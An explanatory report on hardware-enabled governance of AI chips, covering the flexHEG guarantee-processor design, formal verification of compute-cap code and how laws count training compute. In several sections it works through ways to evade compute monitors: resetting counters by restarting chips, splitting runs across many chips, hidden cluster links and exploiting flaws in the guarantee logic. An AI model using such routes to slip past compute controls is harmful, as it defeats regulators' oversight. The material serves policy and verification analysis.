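# Formally Specifying Compute Limits and Usage Rules for AI Chips

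## AI chips, training runs and the proposed guarantee processor

Hardware-enabled governance is a family of proposals for checking or enforcing rules on artificial intelligence through the chips that AI models run on. In the more ambitious versions, a small trusted processor beside each AI chip would monitor the chip's work and stop any that breaks a rule. The rule might cap the computation used to train a model, let a chip run finished models without training new ones, or limit how many chips can work together. Some proposals add a mathematical proof that the processor's code matches a written specification of the rule, but the proof would not show that the specification captures what the people who wrote the rule wanted.

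According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), chips attract this attention because frontier AI development needs very large numbers of them and their supply chain is highly concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips now in use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

### Accelerators and clusters

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large matrix calculations that AI models need. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Nvidia's H100, the common standard of comparison, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP a second. An accelerator keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory next to the processor and runs small programs, called kernels, sent by an ordinary processor (the host CPU).

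Large models need many accelerators. A cluster is a group of accelerators connected to work on one task, and the links between them are the interconnect. Connections get slower with distance. For the H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes a second between the chip and its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink (Nvidia's link between neighbouring accelerators), and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider data-centre network. In Nvidia's newer NVL72 system, NVLink joins 72 accelerators, and network cards connect these groups to each other.

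Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model, with 405 billion adjustable numbers, on 16,000 H100s. The run suffered 466 interruptions over 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware faults. Any monitoring scheme therefore has to cope with chips that fail and leave the cluster mid-run. At their full rated speed, 16,000 H100s would perform about 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 54 days. Real runs never keep every chip at its rated speed, so the number of operations actually spent on the model, called its training compute, was lower. A compute cap would limit this quantity. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model over 56 days on only 2,048 H800s, an export version of the H100 with about half the NVLink bandwidth.

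### One training step and one inference step

A model's weights are its adjustable numbers. They are arranged in layers, and each layer mainly multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Inference means running the model to get outputs, which leaves the weights unchanged. A language model passes text through its layers to produce a probability for each possible next word fragment. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

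A training step begins in the same way. In the forward pass, a batch of examples goes through the layers, and the program compares the outputs with the desired ones to get a single number, the loss, which measures the error. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and calculates how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These sensitivities are the gradient. Finally, the optimizer update moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. In the simplest form, with *w* for a weight, *g* for its gradient and *η* for a small step size, the update is

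*w* ← *w* − *ηg*.

Training takes more computation than running a model, mostly because of the backward pass. Take a layer that computes *y = Wx*, where *W* is the weight matrix and *x* the input. The forward pass needs one matrix multiplication. The backward pass receives *δ*, the sensitivity of the loss to *y*, and needs two more: *δxᵀ*, which gives the gradient for the weights, and *Wᵀδ*, which carries the calculation back to the previous layer. A training step therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as the forward pass alone. The system usually has to keep each layer's *x* in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer, and when many accelerators share the run, they also have to exchange gradients or other intermediate results.

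These features distinguish training from inference in the whole calculation, but they are much harder to find in a single operation, because *Wᵀδ* is a matrix multiplication like any other. Petrie and Aarne similarly point out that when work is distributed, each accelerator, taken alone, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications.

Developers train a model in several phases. Pre-training starts from random weights and runs through enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the trained weights on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and the optimizer changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning therefore includes a lot of ordinary inference, which complicates any rule that allows only one of them.

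### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed design for a rule-checking chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The concept came from David Dalrymple at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report that ARIA commissioned. The design puts the accelerator, its memory and an auxiliary guarantee processor inside one tamper-protected enclosure. Ideally, the guarantee processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, where it could access the data and instructions passing in either direction and part of the accelerator's internal state.

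The guarantee processor could draw on several kinds of evidence. The accelerator's memory would reveal a model's structure, and the kernels would show which calculations the host requested, provided that the accelerator executes what it receives. Network traffic would show which accelerators work together. Built-in performance counters could report operation counts, and power draw would provide a cross-check that an owner cannot easily falsify without altering the hardware.

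How far to trust this evidence depends on where the guarantee processor sits. Petrie and Aarne prefer to place it directly on the path that data must take, an arrangement they call an interlock, because an owner could more easily feed false readings to a device at the edge of the system. For existing chips, they consider the network card the most promising location because third parties could replace it and it can read the accelerator's memory. But NVLink traffic within a group of accelerators would not pass through that card, so the processor would have to reconstruct this part of the work from memory or other records.

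With this evidence, the guarantee processor could keep a log or issue signed receipts for individual pieces of work. If accelerators A, B and C contributed *X*, *Y* and *Z* FLOP to a result, their guarantee processors could combine the three receipts into one stating that the result took *X + Y + Z* FLOP, and then turn that into one stating only that the total was below a limit *L*. A regulator could check the signature on the final receipt without learning how the developer built the model.

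An owner could use the device only to prove such claims. Alternatively, whoever controls its rules could have it enforce them, for instance by blocking operations that would push a training run over a compute limit. The guarantee processor could also stop the accelerator from operating if it lacked a current licence or a recent firmware update. A separate mechanism in the enclosure would handle permanent destruction. When it detected tampering, it would erase secret keys and, in some versions, blow tiny fuses on the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

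The report proposes an open design because the processor is intended for rival states that have no third party they all trust. Each state could inspect the plans and code for hidden surveillance functions or deliberate weaknesses. The rules would be updateable because nobody can foresee which ones AI will require, and because security flaws need repair. An update could take effect only after *k* of *n* authorized parties had signed it, so no government could impose a rule alone. The report gives an update every three months as an example. However, whoever controls the updates would also have considerable power over everyone's chips.

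Dalrymple originally proposed devices that would apply an agreed set of rules on their own, without reporting to any authority. Petrie and colleagues judge this infeasible for at least the early versions, partly because a user's purpose cannot always be determined from the computation. For example, an accelerator that searches software for security holes does the same work whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them. Many safety properties of advanced models are also not defined precisely enough to check automatically. Compute caps, training bans and cluster limits are better candidates for automatic enforcement because they concern the computation itself or the connections between machines.

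Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to check a workload:

- Logs and audits: the system records its operations or takes fingerprints of memory at random moments, and auditors later compare these with the developer's code and data.
- Automated scanning: software sorts unmodified workloads into compliant and non-compliant ones from signs such as power use and communication patterns.
- Declared compute graphs: the developer states each calculation and data transfer, and the guarantee processor checks that the hardware carried them out as declared.
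- Restricted frameworks: developers can reach the accelerator only through a limited set of software commands, which makes forbidden work impossible to express or easier to detect.

They recommend focusing ambitious research on declared compute graphs and using the other approaches for earlier deployment. They argue that flexHEG would need to be ready by 2027 to be part of the large data centres now under construction. But they estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace older chips in frontier development. On those figures, only an add-on device or a change to existing firmware or software could come close to the 2027 target.

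### Tenants and operators

A checking system has to withstand two adversaries with different powers: the operator, who owns or runs the hardware, and the tenant, who rents time on it. A tenant can choose what software to run, disguise a workload or spread it over several accounts, but cannot open a server or rewire a network. An honest operator can help against a dishonest tenant, because a cloud provider knows which machines it has connected for each customer. For domestic regulation, Petrie and Aarne think such trusted intermediaries could verify how customers use accelerators.

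A dishonest operator is a harder problem. For example, a developer with its own data centre might claim to spend 80% of its compute on inference and 20% on training while using the whole facility for one large training run. Such an operator can also add hidden links between supposedly separate clusters, interfere with sensors or attack the firmware physically. If it wants to avoid discovery, seals that reveal tampering may be enough to deter it. If it no longer cares about discovery, only a device that disables the accelerator before the protections fail can enforce the rule.

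One attack that Petrie and Aarne list exploits mistakes in the guarantee logic itself to make the device misclassify a workload. It requires no physical access, so both tenants and operators can attempt it. The forbidden workload can run even when the enclosure is intact and the guarantee code executes exactly as written.

### What exists at the end of 2026

FlexHEG remains a design with limited prototypes. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts at under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They said it would not meet all their security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* described flexHEGs as conceptual hardware modules.

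The closest commercial technology is confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a workload and signs a statement of what software it loaded. According to Petrie and Aarne, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were building on it to produce credible records of how a developer trained a model. Such a record is evidence about work done inside the protected environment, but the developer can still run other software outside it.

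Nvidia presents its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, as a way to find faults and idle capacity. The company introduced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. A program on the customer's servers sends readings to a cloud service, including power, temperature, utilization, memory bandwidth, interconnect health and firmware integrity (Nvidia, 2026). Some of these readings could help someone guess what a chip is doing. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, when the tool launched, that it cannot switch chips off or change their behaviour.

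Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence was at first optional. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to adopt it, so that they can show American auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia puts coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TecnoAndroid, in *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), notes that Nvidia gave no timetable for the requirement, and that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A company can rent chips abroad without importing any. The US Commerce Department has addressed such rentals with separate rules on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026.

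The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips, also deals with location. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Infobae, in *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), on-site inspections, sworn company statements or signals from the chips could each satisfy the requirement. In early December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

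Transformer explains the signal method in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A server at a known place contacts the chip, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The test works equally well whether the chip is training a model, running one or sitting idle.

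Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Act in the House of Representatives, told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a stricter bill in 2027. It would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. This is closer to the licensing function of a flexHEG device, although the plan as Infobae describes it includes no check on the computation that follows.

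## What a proof of the policy code covers, and how it can miss the rule

A processor that checks the computation itself needs the rule written as code, and Petrie and Aarne count mistakes in that code among the ways to defeat the check. Formal verification is a method for excluding such mistakes. A programmer writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a proof that the program meets it. A separate tool, the verifier, checks the proof. Testing covers a finite number of inputs, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out, whereas a proof covers all of them.

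Programmers have already verified an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library in this way. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia appears to have done the same for security logic on small processors inside its GPUs. A program that counts operations and enforces a cap is much smaller than a kernel or a compiler, so verifying it looks feasible.

### The form of the theorem

The theorem would read:

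*If the assumptions A hold, every run of the program P satisfies the specification S.*

A run is any sequence of events the program could encounter, including sequences an attacker chooses. The assumptions would include that the guarantee processor executes its instructions correctly, that nobody can forge a licence or overwrite the program's memory, and that the program receives a report of every operation on the accelerator.

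This leaves three gaps. First, the specification *S* may permit what the rule is meant to forbid, or forbid what it is meant to permit. Second, the program may not directly observe what *S* describes. If *S* mentions floating-point operations, the proof concerns only reports of those operations, which may be incomplete or wrong. Third, the real machine may violate the proof's assumptions. For example, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) found a memory error in the runtime software beneath a verified compression program.

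*claimcheck* (2026) illustrates the gap between rule and specification with a program meant to sort a list. The verifier accepts a proof that the output is in increasing order, as the specification requires. But the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, so a program that always returned an empty list would also pass. The verifier receives only the program and the specification, not the original request. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) similarly concludes that, for software in general, verification can show that a program meets its specification, but people have to judge whether the specification was the right one.

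### One rule, three specifications

Take the rule "no model may be trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP without a licence". An obvious specification is "each chip's counter stays below 10²⁴ unless a licence is present". To make this precise, treat a chip's history as a trace, a list of events in the order in which they happened. Three kinds of event are enough: *start*, when the chip powers up; *op(n)*, when it performs an operation costing *n* FLOP; and *licence*, when it receives a valid licence, which for now never expires. The counter *c* then depends only on the trace *τ*:

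- after *start*, *c* is 0;
- after *op(n)*, *c* has grown by *n*;
- after *licence*, *c* is unchanged.

The specification is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every point of every trace:

*c*(*τ*) < 10²⁴ or *τ* contains a licence.

The program enforces this with a gate. When the host requests an operation that would add *n* to *c*, the gate passes it on only if *c* + *n* is below 10²⁴ or a licence is present. The proof is by induction on the length of the trace. The invariant holds when the chip first starts, since *c* is 0. If it holds after some number of events, it also holds after the next one, because a restart returns *c* to 0, a licence makes the second half of the invariant true, and the gate blocks any operation that would break it. So the invariant holds for every trace, whatever the tenant does.

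The definition of *c* matters because a real counter sits in a register, and a 64-bit register holds numbers only up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An H100 at its peak rate would overflow it in about five hours, and the count would start again from 0. If *c* meant the number in the register, every program with such a register would satisfy the specification, because that number can never reach 10²⁴. If *c* is instead the sum of the operations, the proof for such a program fails and the programmer discovers the mistake. Verification is very good at catching overflow errors like this.

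With a wide enough register the proof goes through, but the rule it enforces is almost empty. At its peak of 990 trillion operations a second, an H100 would need

10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 32 years, to reach the limit. A thousand H100s reach it together in about 12 days, when each counter stands at a thousandth of the limit. Meta's Llama 3 run, counted at full rated speed, would have exceeded the limit 74 times over, with each counter below half a percent of it.

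A regulator might respond by lowering the cap for each chip to 10²¹, since a thousand chips then add up to 10²⁴. The developer can get around this by saving the weights every ten days, switching the chips off and on, and loading the weights again. Each restart returns the counter to 0. In ten rounds, 1,000 chips would use about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on one model, and the invariant would hold throughout. A designer might have a reason to reset the counter. Petrie and Aarne's design for counting FLOP switches each chip off and on to clear its memory and then sets the counter to 0, which is why it needs separate checks on data that enters from outside.

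If the counter survives restarts, the trick fails. But a server that only runs a finished model would also reach 10²¹ FLOP after 12 days at full speed and stop, so the owner would in effect need a licence for almost any sustained use. The stricter cap still misses training on larger clusters. For example, 10,000 chips could train one model for five days, use 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and leave each counter at 4.3 × 10²⁰.

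| Unlicensed run on H100s at full speed | The rule | 10²⁴ per chip since last start | 10²¹ per chip since last start | 10²¹ per chip over its lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips train one model for 20 days | forbids | allows | stops | stops |
| The same run, restarted after 10 days | forbids | allows | allows | stops |
| 10,000 chips train one model for 5 days | forbids | allows | allows | allows |
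| One chip runs a finished model for 30 days | allows | allows | stops | stops |

A programmer could prove code correct for each of these specifications, and no column of verdicts matches the rule's.

Signed receipts would carry the same errors. A regulator might receive a receipt containing only the claim that 1,000 chips had always complied with the 10²⁴ cap, a kind of claim that Petrie and colleagues describe. The claim would be true, but the regulator couldn't tell from it that the chips had all worked on one model.

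### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules are out of reach for a monitor however well someone specifies them. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which ones. He considered mechanisms that follow the steps of a running system and stop it when the next step would break the rule, and called this execution monitoring. The gate in the compute cap is an example. Such a monitor has only the history so far to go on. It has no information about later steps, or about what the system would have done with other inputs. Schneider derived three conditions that an enforceable rule must meet:

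1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

The compute cap is a safety property, a rule that some specific bad thing must never happen. It qualifies because further operations never lower the running total, and there is a definite operation at which a run passes the limit. Schneider notes that some safety properties need a total that grows without bound, but a cap doesn't, because the count can stop at the limit and 80 bits are enough to hold it.

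"Every model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP must eventually undergo a safety evaluation" is not a safety property, because the evaluation could always still happen later. A regulator can often replace such a rule with an enforceable one. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (Davidad) suggested encrypting the weights of models above a threshold and releasing them only after the models pass an evaluation. "No weights leave the enclosure before the evaluation" is a safety property, because it forbids a specific event. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry out the evaluation, but it makes the weights useless until someone does.

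Confidentiality fails Schneider's first condition. Whether a receipt leaks a developer's secrets depends on whether different secrets would have produced a different receipt, which can't be determined from a single run. A monitor can protect secrets only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as that receipts contain only a yes or no answer, issued at fixed times. FlexHEG's privacy promise therefore needs a different kind of proof than its compute cap does.

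Schneider also found safety properties that no monitor can enforce, because the monitor can't prevent the bad event. His example is a limit in seconds on how long a user may wait for a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because halting the program doesn't stop time from passing. The compute cap has the same problem when licences can expire. Suppose a chip has performed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a licence that runs out overnight. If the invariant requires a valid licence, it becomes false when the licence expires, even if the chip is idle. The programmer has to attach the condition to operations instead: no operation may increase the counter if the result would be 10²⁴ or more, unless there is a valid licence. Basin and colleagues (2012) later built this distinction into the theory by separating the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those that it can only observe.

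A limit on a total across chips is a safety property of the whole cluster, but a monitor that relies on one chip's history cannot enforce it. A chip could perform 10²⁰ FLOP while training a small model alone, or perform the same operations as one of 20,000 chips training a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its local history is the same in both cases, the monitor must either stop both runs or allow both. Data arriving from other chips might make the histories differ, but ordinary data doesn't include a count of the computation used to produce it.

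Schneider recommends a separate monitor for each machine where possible, since this reduces communication and the number of trusted components. That works when all the events that matter for a rule happen on one machine. A limit on a total across machines doesn't meet this condition, so the guarantee processors would have to exchange information. Dalrymple mentions two ways to do this: attaching to each piece of data a record of the computation behind it, or checking the whole cluster's computation in advance and having each processor confirm that its chip does its assigned part.

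### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem also limits what can be checked before a computation runs. If some programs have a property that concerns what they compute and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. So a guarantee processor could not always determine from arbitrary code whether the code will ever output altered weights. The related halting problem means it also could not always determine whether a program will ever pass 10²⁴ FLOP. The program could first do an unlimited amount of other work and begin training only if that work finishes. Real machines have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but they have far too many possible states to check them all.

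The theorem does not prevent a monitor from checking steps as they run. The gate adds the compute the next operation will use to the running total and compares the sum with the limit, without predicting what the program will do. Petrie and Aarne make this point about compute graphs that the guarantee processor builds during execution, which record the operations performed and omit branches the program did not take. They think it is unclear how much the theoretical limits matter for accelerator workloads in general.

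Some restricted kinds of program can also be checked before they run. For example, a developer can fully declare in advance the computation for a fixed number of inference steps through an ordinary dense network. This doesn't work for sparse mixture-of-experts models, in which the data determine which parts of the network process them. An analyser can also reject every program it can't analyse, though it will then reject some lawful ones. The theorem doesn't prevent verification of the policy code itself, because the programmer supplies a proof for that particular program.

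Checking steps as they run also has drawbacks. A developer may not learn that a run breaks the cap until it stops, after weeks of work. More importantly, the method works only for rules defined in terms of steps. A monitor can record that a chip multiplied matrices and overwrote part of its memory, but it can't classify this as training unless someone has defined training in terms of such steps.

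### Blocking too much or too little

When a specification cannot match the rule exactly, its author has to choose whether it should block too much or allow too much. Schneider's analysis offers a simple way to err towards blocking, which is to enforce a stricter safety property. A monitor that does this also enforces the original rule, because ruling out additional runs never creates a violation. But, as he points out, the stricter property may also rule out runs that break no rule. In the extreme case, it satisfies every cap in the table above by preventing the chip from running at all.

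The same problem appears in the closest existing work to a verified guarantee processor. In *Micro-Policies* (2015), Azevedo de Amorim, Dénès and colleagues proved that their security monitors stop the machine whenever a program breaks a rule. They acknowledge that a machine that does nothing would satisfy the same theorem. They would also like to prove that the machine stops only when a program breaks a rule, but this doesn't always hold, because the real machine sometimes stops when it reaches limits on memory or number size that the specification's idealized machine ignores. They suggest testing whether the real machine is "live enough".

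For the compute cap, a programmer could aim to prove both that no unlicensed training run passes 10²⁴ FLOP and that the gate never stops a lawful run below, say, 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The gate might allow or stop runs between those figures, depending on errors in the count. A regulator could then see how wide this range is and decide whether it is acceptable. A proof of the first statement alone would not reveal the problem with the inference server in the table.

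Whether a check should err toward strictness or leniency depends on what the device does with the result. If the device only issues receipts, an overly strict check deprives the owner of a receipt, but the owner can show an auditor detailed logs instead. If the device blocks operations, the same mistake interrupts a lawful business. Petrie and Aarne list keeping false alarms rare among their design goals. They roughly guess that the whole system would become a significant burden if it added 1–2% to costs in typical cases, 5% where regulation requires the device, and 20% where there is high-level support for it. Those figures leave little room for a check that regularly stops lawful work.

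### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining three research systems with machine-checked proofs. These systems keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The team found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Unverified systems of the same kind had many protocol bugs, so this is good evidence that the proofs prevented such bugs.

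Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server, for example, crashed when a client's request arrived in more than one piece. A guarantee processor would have a similar layer between its policy code and the sensors or network links that report operations. Three more bugs were in the verification tools. In one case, a build tool reported success when the prover had crashed, so a program asserting something false could pass.

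The other two bugs were in specifications. In IronFleet, one of the three systems, the team changed seven lines of code so that the server no longer discarded duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug. They replied that they had known about the omission, and that their understanding of linearizability, the consistency guarantee in question, did not include the handling of duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Two expert groups disagreed about what linearizability covered even though it is a technical term with a large literature, so regulators and chip owners are likely to disagree more about "training" or "model".

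Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample. But others have found specification bugs since. According to *DafnyCert* (2026), the IronSpec project found ten in six systems verified with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass.

Errors can also arise when the source is already exact. The company Cryspen verified an implementation of ML-KEM, a cryptographic standard that its designers defined mathematically. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) claims to have found two mistakes in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM and one in a correctness proof. Cryspen had said that no bugs had been found in the verified code, and the two companies are in an open dispute, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

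### Policies about the machine and policies about the law

The micro-policies project shows what verification can achieve when the rule concerns only the machine. Its hardware tags every word of memory, for example as an instruction or as data from the network. Before each instruction, the processor looks up whether the policy allows that operation on data with those tags, and which tag to give the result. Under a simple policy, anything computed from untrusted data is also tagged as untrusted. Earlier simulations of the hardware typically showed a slowdown below 10%, though the additions increased chip area by 110%.

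Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues verified four policies, including one that prevents programs from accessing memory that isn't theirs. For each, they described an ideal machine in which the forbidden behaviour is impossible. They then proved that the ideal machine could do everything the tagged machine does. This approach could suit a guarantee processor well, especially since tags could carry a count of operations. But the terms in these four policies, such as "instruction" and "memory address", already have exact meanings inside the machine. Even so, the team writes that specifying a policy at a high level is often challenging.

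Law is not written in such exact terms. France's tax authority runs its income tax rules as a program and has published the code. The French-language article *Catala* (2022) picks out one expression in it, asks which article of law it models, and concludes that only the person who wrote it could know. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes a replacement for the authority's software tools. Its developers worked out a formal definition of the existing system by studying it, then checked the definition against the authority's private tests. The result has a precise meaning, but it captures what the old system did, including any misreading of the law.

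Catala, a programming language for tax and benefits law, puts the matching code beside each passage of the law in the same file, so that a lawyer and a programmer can work through it together. The team behind it includes a law lecturer as well as computer scientists, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026). Lawyers are not expected to write the code, according to *Catala* (2021), the paper that presented the language. To check whether lawyers could read it, the developers gave part of the US tax code written in Catala to 18 law students with no programming experience. This small study tested readability and did not measure how often lawyers notice a wrong translation.

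A compute rule could use the same format, with each clause of the regulation next to the formula meant to express it. In the example above, a lawyer reading "no model may be trained" beside "each chip's counter" might well notice that the word "model" is missing from the second. The restart trick would be harder to spot, because the lawyer would need to know when the counter goes back to 0.

### How much proofs are worth

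Dalrymple makes the most confident case for proofs. He argues that HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, showed between 2013 and 2017 that programmers can create software with no exploitable bugs, so a defender with enough resources wins against any purely software attack. He expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper, and thinks the remaining work is mainly development, such as verifying Nvidia's drivers for the verified kernel seL4. He is less certain about protection against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

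*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports proofs of existing cryptographic libraries in hours, which supports the claim about how much work proofs take. One proof covers a widely available implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, without any change to the code that runs. It leaves out the faster versions written for particular processors' parallel instructions. The AI system also did not have to invent the specification, which was a formal version of a published internet standard.

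The kind of security that Dalrymple describes matters a great deal for a guarantee processor, because without it a tenant could break into the device and switch the rule off. But a device with "no exploitable bugs" could still enforce the useless 10²⁴ cap. Making proofs easier to produce would not fix that cap. It would make the specification a larger share of the remaining work, and *Intent Formalization* already identifies missing specifications as a key bottleneck for verified software.

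Schneider illustrates the difficulty with a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The formal version works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, some of which may be deep in the system. Finding them all takes detailed knowledge of the system, and a proof can't show that the list is complete. For a compute cap, the corresponding list would cover every unit on the chip that can do useful arithmetic, every number format and every route by which earlier work can enter a run.

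How serious this is depends on the rule. Petrie and Aarne expect that once the guarantee processors have an accurate compute graph, it will be relatively straightforward to count the linked accelerators or the FLOP that contributed to an output. They leave higher-level checks for later, such as whether gradient descent or reinforcement learning is taking place and whether a developer ran its evaluations properly. They estimate about 4 person-years of work for the basic checks and 10 or more for exploring the higher-level ones. To assess whether these checks are robust, they propose having a red team try to get forbidden workloads past them.

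## Counting the compute that goes into a model

A chip can count its own operations, at least roughly, but a compute cap also needs a rule for which operations count toward a particular model. Existing laws and proposals use different rules, so code that correctly implements one can contradict another.

### The thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one able to perform a wide range of tasks, poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may submit arguments against the presumption with its notification. In July 2026 the EU postponed many other duties under the Act but left those for general-purpose models in place, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus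 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act contains little on how to count training compute. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains to providers how to estimate it. The Commission expects to revise the guidelines, and they do not bind providers because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are still the most detailed official counting rules among the texts discussed here.

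California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including both initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers above the threshold must meet transparency and incident-reporting requirements, with penalties of up to $1 million, according to Rahman (2026) in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. The federal Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

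*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with much lower limits. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would be present at the facility.

The draft separately bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training means any training run after a model's pre-training, and any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Many have public weights, so a treaty could not stop people from running them, but it could limit how much further anyone trains them.

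These thresholds differ widely. Rahman gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The draft treaty would have banned both training runs. The EU's presumption covers a model with Llama's training compute but not one with DeepSeek-V3's, and California's law covers neither. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, two others would ban it above 10²⁷, and four include no threshold.

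### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and failed runs

A threshold applies either to a model or to a training run, and the choice affects everything a developer does after pre-training. The table compares how the four texts treat the cases that cause the most trouble. Synthetic data means training examples generated by another model or by an earlier version of the same one.

| | Threshold | Fine-tuning | Synthetic data | Failed runs |
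|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the guidelines | 10²⁵ per model | adds to the total if the same provider does it | adds to the total, unless the data are public | mostly excluded |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ per model | adds to the total | no rule | no rule |
| Executive Order 14110 (until January 2025) | 10²⁶ per run | no rule | no rule | no rule |
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ per run | separate cap of 10²³ per run | no rule | each counts as a run |

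The draft treaty defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large hyperparameter searches. In a hyperparameter search, a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings and keeps the best. A run that produces a useless model therefore still counts against the cap. Generating synthetic data does not count under this definition because it changes no parameters.

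The European Commission starts from the opposite end and asks what made the model more capable. Its general rule is that providers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Compute for synthetic data that is publicly accessible does not count, since it may be indistinguishable from other public data. Providers may also leave out:

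- evaluations and other diagnostic work;
- research that improved the model only through lessons that people learned from it, and synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer threw away;
- the training of helper models, such as the reward models that score outputs in reinforcement learning;
- the training of a larger model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation;
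- repeated calculations that a developer performs only to save memory.

These exclusions make legal sense, but some of them would be very hard to specify formally. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model with different settings, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, and releases the best. If its engineers studied the two weaker versions and learned from them, the total would seem to be 4 × 10²⁴ under the exclusion for human lessons. If a program picked the winner automatically, the case looks more like the 100 samples, and the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. The chips would perform identical operations in both cases. Under the draft treaty, the whole search would probably count as a single run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

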